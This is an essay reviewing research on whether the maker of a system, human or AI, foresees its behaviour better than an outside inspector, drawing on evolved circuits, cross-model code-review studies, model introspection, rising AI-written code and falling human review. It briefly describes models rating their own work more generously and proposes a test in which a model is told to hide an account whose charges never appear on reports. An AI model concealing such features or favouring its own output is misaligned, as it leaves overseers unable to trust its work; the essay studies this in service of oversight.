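By a secret I mean a fact about the system that the maker knows but that isn't visible in the system, such as a hidden password that opens every account. Some hidden properties can't feasibly be found by inspection, however able the inspector is. Yet a secret is the easiest of the three to hand over, because the maker can state it in one sentence and the listener needs no feel for the design. The only obstacle is that the maker may not want to share it.

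Even a willing maker can never finish explaining the reasons behind a system, but an inspector can work out a lot of them alone. The inspector may be unable to find a well-hidden secret without help, though a willing maker could reveal it in a sentence. An inspector can also check an explanation, at least roughly, by seeing whether it predicts what the system does. There is no similar check on a maker's claim that nothing else is hidden in the system.

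A maker's lead over an inspector depends heavily on whether the maker cooperates. If the maker answers questions honestly, most of the remaining lead is the unspoken part of the theory Naur described, which matters mainly when the system has to change. A dishonest maker also knows things it has deliberately hidden from the inspector.

### Makers who don't know

All of this assumes that the maker has knowledge to pass on, but a person can make something without understanding it. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (2000) recalls that his son once built a television from a kit by carefully following the manual, and had no more idea of how television works than before.

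Dretske's title is a version of the strong principle. He believes it, though he admits he can't say exactly what the words have to mean for it to be true. People can understand a thing and still be unable to build it, because they can't afford the parts or because the police won't let them. The television example shows that being able to make something isn't enough for knowing how it works. Dretske also imagines making a "gizmo" by soldering a "snaggle" to a "radzak". If you don't know what snaggles and radzaks do, you won't learn much about gizmos from joining them.

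The son did learn that a television can be made from those parts and in what order they go together. Schummer calls this knowledge trivial because anyone who succeeds in making something gets it automatically, and he applies the same reasoning to modern biology. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome, into which its makers had written, in code, "What I cannot build, I cannot understand". Schummer responds to such claims that building an organism gives you a recipe and a proof that it can be done, but whether you understand the organism any better depends on how you built it. Nineteenth-century chemists did learn a compound's structure by making it, because they started with substances whose structure they knew and worked in small steps, each of which they could explain.

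The son has no authorship advantage because he chose nothing. The advantage belongs to the kit's designer, who chose the circuit, even if that designer never touched a soldering iron. Most real designers are somewhere in between. A programmer who builds a payment system out of ready-made components knows why they are connected as they are, but may know as little about how those components work inside as the son knew about his. The programmer has special knowledge only down to the level at which they made choices.

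The maker also has to remember the choices. Suppose a programmer opens a file after fifteen years, thinks it is badly written, and then sees their own name at the top. They chose every feature for a reason but have forgotten the reasons. They will probably still do a little better than a stranger, because they tend to solve problems the same way they did then and can guess what they were thinking. Vico's reader gets the same kind of help with Roman law. Experiments on people reading their own code bear on how quickly this lead fades. For whatever they can't guess, the programmer is now an inspector, and a colleague who kept the old notes is better placed, because knowledge of a thing years later comes from memories and records, not from having made it.

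### Designs that nobody thought of

The claim that a maker knows more than an inspector is hardest to defend when the design comes out of a search. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, described an electronic circuit that no person had designed. Thompson used a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by loading a new string of bits, and limited the circuit to 100 cells. It had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output steadily high for one and steadily low for the other. Thompson provided no clock, which an engineer would normally want for this task because a cell switches in billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

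A computer started with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played the tones, and scored how well the chip's output separated the tones. It then made a new set by mixing the best-scoring strings and changing a few bits at random. After a few thousand rounds, the chip could separate the tones.

To find out how, Thompson had to inspect his own circuit. He held one cell after another at a fixed value to see which ones mattered, much as a geneticist disables a gene. Some cells mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. They presumably affected the rest of the circuit through some physical side effect in the silicon that the chip's designers never meant anyone to use. The circuit also performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip, or when the temperature went too far outside the range in which it had evolved.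 Later work with his colleague Paul Layzell explained much of the circuit's behaviour, but not all.

Radio chips are a more recent and more practical example. At very high frequencies, the shape of the metal on a chip determines what happens to the signal, and engineers usually pick a familiar shape and adjust it. In a paper published at the end of 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and their collaborators trained a neural network to predict how metal of almost any shape would behave, then had a computer search for shapes with the behaviour they wanted. The search took minutes. They built working chips from the results, including amplifiers that handle a wide range of frequencies. The shapes look like random blotches, and Sengupta said humans can't really understand them.

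The Princeton group understood its design better than Thompson at first understood his. The physics of metal and radio waves is well known, and the group could simulate any shape and then measure the chip. They didn't know why a given patch of metal was where it was, but neither did anyone else. Another engineer with the same simulator could learn as much about the finished shape as they could, so for the shape itself the authorship advantage was close to zero.

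Searches often leave a complete record of the options they rejected. A computer can store every string of bits it tried on Thompson's chip, which is far more than any human designer writes down. But this record is much less useful, because it gives each string a score, such as 0.61, that applies only to that string, and it doesn't give a reason. The engineer who rejected 38 metres can tell you about the campsite, and will think of it again when someone proposes 37.

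A search can also produce a design with properties that no one knows about, not even its maker. Thompson's circuit depended on the temperature, though no one had decided that it should. If it had been tested in a room that never got warm, an honest maker would have said there was nothing to report.

How much a search reduces the maker's understanding depends on what it searches over. If the dam's engineer uses a computer to try every threshold from 35 to 45 metres and picks the one with the least flooding, the engineer still knows what a threshold does and what will happen when the water reaches it. That search set only a number, whereas Thompson's determined everything except the task. Schummer describes a similar contrast in the attempt to make a cell with as few genes as possible. Biologists can remove genes by trial and error until they can remove no more, or they can use their knowledge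 of genetics to work out which ones the cell doesn't need. Both methods might produce the same cell, but only the biologists who reasoned their way to it would know why the remaining genes were still there.

### Which kinds of making give knowledge

Asking the maker what would have happened without a particular feature sorts these cases fairly well. Hobbes's geometer, the dam's engineer and most of group A can answer immediately, but the boy with the television can't. The programmer with the fifteen-year-old file has to read it first, like anyone else, and Thompson had to run the experiment. Making something gives knowledge of a feature when the maker chose that feature for what it would do, understood the parts well enough to be right about that, and hasn't forgotten.

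How much more a maker knows than an inspector can differ from one feature to the next in the same system. An ordinary program contains some parts that its author reasoned out, some copied from elsewhere, and some adjusted at random until the tests passed. The author will know much more than the inspector about the reasoned parts and anything deliberately hidden, but little or nothing more about the rest.

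This also limits the premise that an AI foresees much of what its designs will do. The premise is plausible for an AI that chooses features for reasons and remembers them, but much less plausible for one that generates a thousand versions and submits whichever passes the tests. If more AI design comes to work in the second way, the authorship advantage could shrink as AI builds more, but only because the designer would no longer know what the systems will do and so couldn't tell overseers.

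## Whether AI systems know what they have built

Suppose a company's AI coding agent writes a billing system on Monday, and on Friday the system charges a customer twice. Somebody asks the same agent why, but in a new session that starts with only the code and the question. If the agent had a reason on Monday for retrying failed payments three times, it now has to guess what that reason was.

A maker's advantage depends on still remembering the reasons for each choice. With an AI, it is less clear than with a human engineer whose memory counts, because there are several candidates.

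### Who the author is

The narrowest candidate is the running instance, the one session that wrote the code. A language model works from the text in its current session and from numbers it computes as it reads that text. Song (2026) notes in *Cross-Context Review* that a new session remembers nothing of earlier ones, however recent. Coding agents can save notes and plans that would help a later session recover some of the reasons behind the code, but they would help anyone else who read them do the same.

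A wider candidate is the model. Every session runs on the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so Friday's session tends to solve problems the way Monday's did. Friday's session is like the programmer with the fifteen-year-old file. If the company switched to a newer version between those days, the new version's habits will probably be similar but not identical. The widest candidate is all models trained in much the same way, including other companies' models that learned from much of the same text.

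The running instance does have something that the model lacks, which is a trace of its own earlier choices. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and then report whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. When they forced the answer to begin "Haggis is", the instance usually reported that someone else had written it. It had settled on a food before producing its first word, and the numbers it had computed while reading the request held a trace of that choice. When Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced those numbers with ones from a request that did ask about haggis, the instance stopped reporting that the opening was someone else's. Across five topics, the probability it gave that someone else had written the opening was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the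 swap. Afterward, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

Within a session, an AI can hold an intention it never wrote down and later compare its output with that intention. Unspoken intentions are hard for human makers to pass on, as Naur argued about programmers. An AI's are easier to pass on because its internal numbers are computed from the text and the weights. A copy of the same model that reads the complete text of Monday's session will compute nearly the same numbers, while a different model can read the words but won't reproduce those numbers. In practice, the complete text may no longer exist, since the early parts of long sessions are often replaced with summaries.

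How to measure the authorship advantage also depends on which candidate counts as the author. The test with two copies of one model measures only the advantage that comes from the session, because anything the copies know through their shared weights helps both equally and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. To measure the advantage that comes from the weights, the reader has to be an unrelated model of the same ability.

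### Two models review each other's code

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews by the model that wrote the code with reviews by a different model. It used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, all newer than the models' training data. The writer produced a Python program for each problem. The reviewer then received the problem and the draft, looked for bugs, and returned a final program, which could be the draft unchanged. The reviewer couldn't run any code. Hidden tests decided whether the final program passed.

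The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5, and each reviewed both its own drafts and the other's.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |

Both reviewers improved Codex's drafts by more than chance would explain. Codex's reviews made Claude's drafts worse, though the effect was only just significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046). Claude's reviews of its own drafts made no overall difference.

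Having written a program did not seem to give a model a large advantage in reviewing it. Claude was the best reviewer of its own drafts, but more of Codex's drafts worked after Claude reviewed them than after Codex did, even though Claude had never seen them before.

These figures can roughly separate the advantage of greater ability from the advantage of reviewing one's own work. Of Codex's drafts, 104 passed after Claude reviewed them and 98 after Codex did, a difference of 6. Of Claude's drafts, 106 passed after Claude's review and 96 after Codex's, a difference of 10. If Claude's greater ability adds the same number of passing tasks on either set of drafts, and both models get the same bonus for reviewing their own work, then the bonus reduces Claude's lead on Codex's drafts and increases it on Claude's own. Under these assumptions, ability is worth 8 tasks and authorship 2, or about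 7 and 2 percentage points.

Two tasks could easily be luck. The assumptions are also doubtful, because Codex left 33 failing drafts to repair and Claude left only 10. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude does more of its checking while writing, since it took 86 seconds per draft while Codex took 38. That would leave little to find on a second look. A few of the outcomes also have nothing to do with understanding a program. For example, one of Claude's successful repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading the code.

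Some of the damage may come from the instructions, which always required the reviewer to return a whole program. Codex sometimes responded by starting again, and in one case it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. If the reviewer had only been asked to list possible errors, it would not have broken any working code.

The experiment tests only part of the question, because every review took place in a fresh session. When Codex reviewed Codex, the reviewer had the same weights as the writer but no memory of writing what it reviewed. The result therefore concerns only the habits that the copies share, which seem to have helped the reviewer little here.

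Contest problems are also a poor test of whether makers have special knowledge of what they built. The problem statement gives the program's entire purpose, and the program is short enough to read in full. It doesn't connect to other systems and nobody will need to change it later, so the kind of advantage group A had in Naur's compiler story can't appear. The writers also weren't trying to hide anything. Even if the authorship advantage is small on these 116 tasks, it could still be large on a billing system that took a month to build.

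### Reviews with and without the session's history

Song came closer to testing memory. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, each with five deliberate errors added, for a total of 150 errors. The same model then looked for the errors with different amounts of information. The F1 score in the table combines the share of errors that a review found with the share of its complaints that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

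| What the reviewer had | F1 |
|---|---|
| The finished work only | 28.6 |
| The whole session that produced the work | 27.1 |
| The finished work and the original request | 23.8 |
| The whole session and an earlier review | 21.7 |

Having the session's history made no clear difference. The 1.5-point gap between the top two rows isn't statistically significant (p = 0.26), and the score for the finished work alone fell from 37.2 to 23.7 between the first and third runs of the experiment. Reviewers with the history found slightly more of the errors (28.3% against 27.1%) but also raised more false alarms. A second review did better in a fresh session than in the old one, and this was the only difference that held up.

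An earlier version of the paper reported that fresh sessions did better than a single review in the original session. Song withdrew this claim after finding that 92% of the problems reported in one run of the same-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file. Nobody could tell whether the model had really produced them. Without that run, the difference was no longer significant.

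There are other reasons not to rely on this comparison. Reviews from the sessions with the history were in Korean and those from the fresh sessions were in English, but both were scored against Korean descriptions of the errors. A more serious problem is the kind of error used. Knowing why a billing system retries a payment three times helps someone predict what it will do when a bank is slow to answer, but it helps much less with spotting a wrong date that was deliberately added to the document.

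The session history can also make review worse. Song expected a reviewer who could see the whole session to defend earlier decisions, and cited tests by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it came from elsewhere. An AI with access to its earlier reasoning knows more about the design but, like Floridi's Alice with the salt, may be less likely to notice where the code departs from it. An experiment that counts only errors found would not separate these two effects, which could cancel out.

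### Recognising and favouring one's own work

A fresh session might guess a program's purpose better if it could tell that its own model had written the program. When asked directly, models have mostly failed to recognize their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on texts that the ten had written. Most models scored below the 90% they would have got by answering "not mine" every time. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance.

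Asvin G. and Lindsey found that language models show a kind of recognition of their own writing without being asked about it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities. Low entropy means the model is confident about what comes next. Five models each read their own and the other four's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The effect was missing in models with about 2 billion weights and grew with size. It was also missing in a model trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns such a model into an assistant.

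The tests used simple chat prompts and models well behind the best ones, so frontier models may recognise their own code better or worse. A model can also find a piece of text unsurprising without knowing why it was written that way. This familiarity might even make a mistake harder to see, if the model would have made the same one.

There is some evidence that this happens with code. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared incorrect solutions to contest problems by which tests they failed. AI models' solutions tended to fail the same tests, especially when they came from the same model, while people's mistakes varied much more. A model that reviews code written by another copy of itself may therefore share the misunderstanding that caused the bug.

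One of their results looks more like self-knowledge. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, judged people's solutions less accurately as problems got harder, but it judged its own solutions more accurately on the hardest problems. This may only mean that it marked its own solutions to very hard problems wrong by default, which would usually be correct because most of them are wrong.

Whether models favour their own code is a separate question from whether they recognise it. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models write Java and Python functions, then judge whether their own functions, each other's and some written by people were correct. They compared these judgements with test results for 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions. Only GPT-4-turbo rated its own code noticeably more generously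 than other models' code. On Java, it overrated its own functions by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and other models' functions by 0.19 to 0.35. Even this difference counted as negligible in size under the statistical test used.

All eight models underrated the code that people had written, GPT-4-turbo by 0.47. This is better read as a sign of poor judging than of prejudice against human programmers. Crupi and colleagues had removed every problem whose human solution failed its tests, so all the remaining human functions were correct and a judge could only err by underrating them. Even GPT-4-turbo, the best of the judges, accepted half of the faulty Java functions.

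The other judges were GPT-3.5-turbo and versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the study is weak evidence about current ones. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate the same work, including code, as more correct when it is presented as their own, and that the effect is strongest when the code is wrong.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

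A model might still know things about itself that no outsider could learn by watching it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, calls this the privileged access hypothesis. If it is true, a model is more likely than an equally able outsider to explain why it made a design choice, even after the session has ended.

The usual test compares how well two models predict the behaviour of one of them. Researchers train the first model to predict its own behaviour and train the second on the same data about the first. In an influential version by Binder and colleagues, models had to predict details such as the second character of the answer they would give to a question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models predicted their own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same data did.

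A lead of this kind is hard to interpret. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the two models may differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so one may predict better for reasons unrelated to introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and that a model has no advantage in predicting itself beyond what this similarity explains.

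The largest lead for self-prediction is in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end. They then trained Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and to what. Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, and Llama 58.1%. Without the training, Qwen was right 8.9% of the time, so whatever access it had to its own workings was of little use before training.

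In another of their experiments, models described what patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B represented. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for matching the reference descriptions. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, which isn't significantly different, while Qwen scored 70.3. A closely related model therefore did as well on this task as the model being described. If the same applies to design choices, a successor would be able to explain the reasons for old code nearly as well as the model that wrote it.

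Results from more natural behaviour are less favourable. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd responses that models gave to real users' prompts and tested what caused them. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a small function that generates random numbers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effect of such edits on themselves and on each other. For each model, the other predicted the effects as accurately as the model itself did.

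Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that untrained models have a small advantage over other models in explaining their own answers. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each explain its answer. A second model then tried to predict what the first would say about a slightly different patient. Seeing the explanation reduced the second model's errors by 11% to 37%. An explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer reduced them by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points less.

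Part of this advantage may come from the reasoning a model does before answering, which it can consult later in the session when it explains its answer. The Gemma models don't reason in this way and had the smallest advantage, 1.7 points. Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of explanations misled every model that relied on them. For example, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car away from four men towards four women and explained that it would not take active measures, but it did swerve when the sexes were swapped.

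Judging whether one's answer is correct is closer to reviewing one's own code. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity as it read a question to try to predict whether it would answer correctly. In most cases, another model's activity on the same question predicted this about as well. But the models tended to get the same questions right, so a signal that predicted one model's success would also predict another's. When exactly one of the two models was right, a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. That makes sense if the extra information in a model's own activity is whether it remembers a fact. Working out what a program does is probably more like the mathematics.

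*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models had no advantage in judging their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict which of their own and each other's answers would be correct. In one comparison Qwen did better than Llama on both sets, so a model's strength mattered more than whether it had written the answers, as in the code reviews. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4o-latest could distinguish its correct contest programs from its incorrect ones fairly well, scoring 0.84 where guessing scores 0.5. But it tested models only on their own solutions, so it can't show whether a judge that hadn't written the programs would have done worse.

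Perhaps the simplest test uses temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes comparing a model's report of its own temperature with a report from another model that sees only the same prompt and sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'.

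A model's private knowledge of itself appears to be small and to depend on the task, and other models in its family seem to share some of it. Even perfect self-prediction would not let a model foresee what a program will do. The billing system runs the same way whoever wrote it, and a model can predict its own answer about the system without knowing whether that answer is true. Self-knowledge would mainly help explain why the limit is three retries, but Friday's session is likely to produce a plausible reconstruction that nobody can check against Monday's reasons.

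### Measuring the head start directly

None of these experiments has readers predict what a system will do while varying only what they know about how it was made, with ability and the finished system held fixed. Such an experiment would not be very difficult. A model would build several dozen systems of a few thousand lines each, from requests that leave real decisions open, such as a billing system for a chain of gyms. Five readers would then answer the same questions.

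| Reader | What it gets besides the code |
|---|---|
| The session that wrote the system | Everything it had |
| A new session of the same model | The complete text of the writing session |
| A new session of the same model | A design record that the writer prepared |
| A new session of the same model | Nothing |
| An unrelated model of equal ability | Nothing |

People who have read the code but not the writing session would set the questions, so that the questions don't favour the author. One question might be how much a member pays after cancelling on 31 January and rejoining the next day. The researchers would run the system to find the answer, but no reader could run it, and all readers would have the same amount of computation. To find an unrelated model as capable as the author, the researchers would compare candidates with the author on systems that neither had written.

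The authorship advantage is how much better the original session does than the copy with only the code. The copy with the complete text should do about as well as the original, since it can recompute nearly everything the original had. Testing the copy with the design record would show how much of the advantage remains when the information has to fit in a document short enough for a person to read, which matters more to an overseer. If the copy with only the code does better than the unrelated model, the difference comes from habits in the weights.

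The writing session would also contain far more text than the readers with only the code would see, and extra text can distract a model. To control for this, another copy could receive the code along with an equally long session about a different project. All readers should work in the same language to avoid Song's problem.

If exactly one of the two readers is right on a fifth of the questions, the experiment would need more than 600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point lead. It would need even more because questions about the same system tend to be easy or hard together. With 116 questions and the same rate of disagreement, the experiment would be likely to detect only a lead of about 12 points or more.

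The leads might vary a lot with the question, so the researchers should ask some questions about what the system does now and others about what would break if someone changed it. Naur would expect the maker to be furthest ahead on the second kind. In some systems, the researchers should also instruct the writer to hide something, such as an account whose charges never appear on any report. They should score the questions about it separately, because one hidden account would barely change the average. If fresh copies found such accounts more often than the unrelated model did, they would be getting an idea of where to look from the weights alone.

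## How much AI builds and how much of it people understand

In the model of the foresight gap, the AI-built share and the fraction of what AI has built that people foresee both depend on what is happening in the world now. The earlier calculations set that fraction at values from about a quarter to four fifths. Almost all the evidence on either quantity comes from software.

### What companies count as AI-written

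In April 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. The figure was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the fuller wording, "AI-generated and approved by engineers".

The figure covers only new code, so it leaves out the older code that Google still runs. It also doesn't show who decided what the code should do. If an engineer tells an AI to retry failed payments three times, the engineer has made that choice and knows the reason for it. But an engineer who asks for a billing system and approves the result may not know that it retries payments at all. The 75% includes both kinds of code. Pichai also said that Google's engineers now supervise teams of AI agents, where they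 used to prompt an AI to complete their code. That suggests requests as broad as "build a billing system" are becoming more common.

Semafor describes Meta as aiming for similar levels, but Meta's target is for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If all its engineers wrote the same amount, Meta could reach that target with AI producing just under half of its code (0.65 × 0.75 = 0.49).

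The most detailed figures come from an unnamed, mid-sized software firm. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. They counted pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a shared program that colleagues can comment on before anyone merges them. The firm labels the ones it attributes to AI, and the labelled share rose from almost none to about 90% over the period. The researchers couldn't observe how the firm decided which pull requests to label.

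AI can write 90% of new changes and still have written only a minority of the code. The firm's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million over roughly the same period. Unless developers also rewrote a lot of the old code, at most 2.5 million of the 6.5 million lines, or 38%, are new, and people wrote many of those before AI began writing most of the changes.

AI's work was also concentrated in the newer parts of the firm's code. When developers started using AI, their output rose by about 44% in code collections created since 2022. In older ones it rose by about 12%, which could have been chance. If the firm's customers depend mostly on its core program, which dates from 2012, AI is responsible for a smaller share of what the software does for them than of its lines of code. So a company can truthfully report that AI writes nine tenths of its new code while AI-written code accounts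 for well under half of what its software does. That share could rise fast, since the firm now produces about three times as many changes as it did in early 2025.

Surveys mostly count the developers who use AI. A paper by He and colleagues cites a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. It also cites a 2025 report by Google, a seller of AI coding tools, that put adoption at 90%. Neither number measures how much of the code AI designed.

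The claim that AI is building more of the world is currently well supported for new software but close to guesswork for everything else, because there seem to be no comparable figures outside software. The Princeton radio chips show that a computer search can design working hardware, but chipmakers, construction firms and electricity companies don't report what share of their designs comes from AI. Code is unusually easy to count because the tools keep a log and every change has a named author. It isn't obvious how to measure AI's share of a hospital building. Much of a power grid is decades old, so the AI-built share there would stay small for years even if AI designed every new part.

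### Review at a company that tripled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the firm that He and colleagues studied set engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, they had roughly doubled them. Total pull requests were by then 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
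|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the shares and the total have about the same starting point, human reviewers wrote comments on two thirds more pull requests than before (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 = 1.67), while the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11 = 9.0). The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of unreviewed code grew by even more.

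This is close to the case of fixed human attention in the earlier model. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while the number they approved without comment doubled. A reviewer who approved without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have only glanced at the code. With the model's invented numbers, people had to read five sixths (83%) of AI's output to stop the gap from growing. The share read at this firm fell from 89% to 68%, even counting every silent approval as a careful reading.

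The decline happened because there were too many changes to review, not because the AI's changes were harder to review. Pull requests with the AI label were as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same developer in the same month. They got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging, so people gave an AI's change at least as much attention as a colleague's when they reviewed it. Late in the study, the firm also began to let some pull requests through with only an AI review. If it chose the ones where little could go wrong, people may have foreseen more than the drop to 68% suggests.

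None of this did visible damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, usually a sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is some evidence that much of the lost review hadn't been catching many problems. But these measures record only failures that somebody noticed quickly, so they would miss a weakness that matters once a year. The data from He and colleagues also didn't cover outages or how hard the code is to maintain.

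The firm also isn't typical. It didn't limit how much AI its developers could use, and it had many new projects. He and colleagues treat the firm's productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry.

The person who asked for a change might also understand it, as well as the reviewers. In the past, that person usually wrote the code too, so at least one employee knew what each part did, and a firm could get by with light review.

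### Cognitive debt

Software engineers have started to use the term "cognitive debt" for what happens when nobody understands a system. It extends an older metaphor, "technical debt", which refers to the later problems programmers create by shipping code in a hurry. Margaret-Anne Storey, in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), applies the term to a team that gradually loses its shared understanding of a system. Other researchers apply it to individuals, or to a general decline in how hard people think when AI helps them.

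*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) defines cognitive debt in a way that is easier to test. A person has cognitive debt if they understand a system less well than they need to for a particular task. The foresight gap is different because it compares people with AI systems. A developer who never has to touch the billing system has no cognitive debt for it, even if an AI foresees far more about it than they do. And if a program confuses people and AI equally, people have a lot of cognitive debt even though there is no foresight gap.

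### Finding errors in one's own code

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three small programming tasks: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant wrote one program by hand, produced another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the remaining task. Participants didn't know that a test of their understanding would follow.

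The experimenter then planted errors in the programs, for example by adding one to a number or reversing a condition. Participants looked for the errors in the program they had written, the one they had generated, and a ready-made solution to the task they hadn't done.

| Program | Errors planted | Errors found, on average | Share found | Seconds per error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 4 | 3.5 | 88.5% | 32.5 |
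| Generated with a chatbot | 4 | 3.2 | 80.0% | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 5 | 3.3 | 66.9% | 87.2 |

People found 11% more of the errors in their own code than in generated code, and finished 20% sooner. The comparison with unseen code is more relevant here because it comes close to measuring a human authorship advantage. Authors found 88.5% of the errors and inspectors 66.9%, a lead of about 22 points. Every participant took both roles, and the tasks were randomly assigned to those roles, so ability was the same for authors and inspectors.

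That lead is probably too large. The unseen programs had five errors and the others four, so that people wouldn't expect a fixed number. Someone who had already found four errors in each of two programs might still have stopped at four in the third and scored only 80%. People found almost as many errors in unseen code as in their own, and slightly more than in the code they had generated.

The difference in time is more convincing. Inspectors took 2.7 times as long per error as authors did, even though having five errors to find should have made it easier to come across one. About 13% of the places inspectors marked contained no planted error, compared with 2% for authors.

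Having made the choices explains only part of this lead. Participants spent nearly 25 minutes writing the program by hand, including running and testing it, while the inspectors had only read a description of the task. If the inspectors had first spent 25 minutes studying the unseen program, they might have closed much of the gap. Two of the three unseen programs came from an AI, so familiarity with their own style may also have helped the people who wrote by hand.

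Memory also mattered a lot. For 59% of the errors they found in their own code, participants said they had remembered how the original looked. An author who remembers writing "less than" and now sees "greater than" can spot the change without working out what the program does. This helps authors catch tampering, but not their own mistakes, which look the way they remember them. It is also probably the first kind of knowledge a person would lose. Oertel and colleagues tested everyone in the same session, so their results don't show how much of the lead would remain after a month.

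On the adjusted times, people who used the chatbot were 46 seconds per error faster than inspectors, and authors were 55 seconds faster, so asking for the code and trying it out gave chatbot users about 83% of the authors' advantage. They remembered only 34% of the errors they found, but prompting and testing had evidently taught them something. Those who pasted in more of the chatbot's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find errors.

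Using the chatbot was worthwhile for programs this small. It saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to their search for errors, though they also missed more errors. Ten participants admitted that they had barely checked the generated code. One said, "tests pass, zap, done". Some participants who had noticed no difference in their understanding expected one to appear in larger programs.

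### Students who let an agent write the code

Coding agents leave less for the user to do than chatbots because they edit the program directly. A chatbot user still has to move code into the program and make it fit. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses on a 5-by-5 board. Half used an agent. The others had a chatbot that explained syntax and gave a few lines of generic example code but refused to do the task, so they had to write most of the program themselves.

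Afterwards the students answered questions about their own code, without being able to look at it except for the snippets in the questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

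Agent users scored close to the 50% that guessing would give on the question about the two snippets, so they could barely recognise the code they had handed in minutes earlier. They also did much worse at stating what a piece of it was for. But they were just as good at predicting what a change would do, which is the closest of the four questions to foresight.

Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy. That doesn't fully explain the result, because scores of about 75% leave room for a difference to appear. But with so few students, the true difference could be as large as 17 points in either direction.

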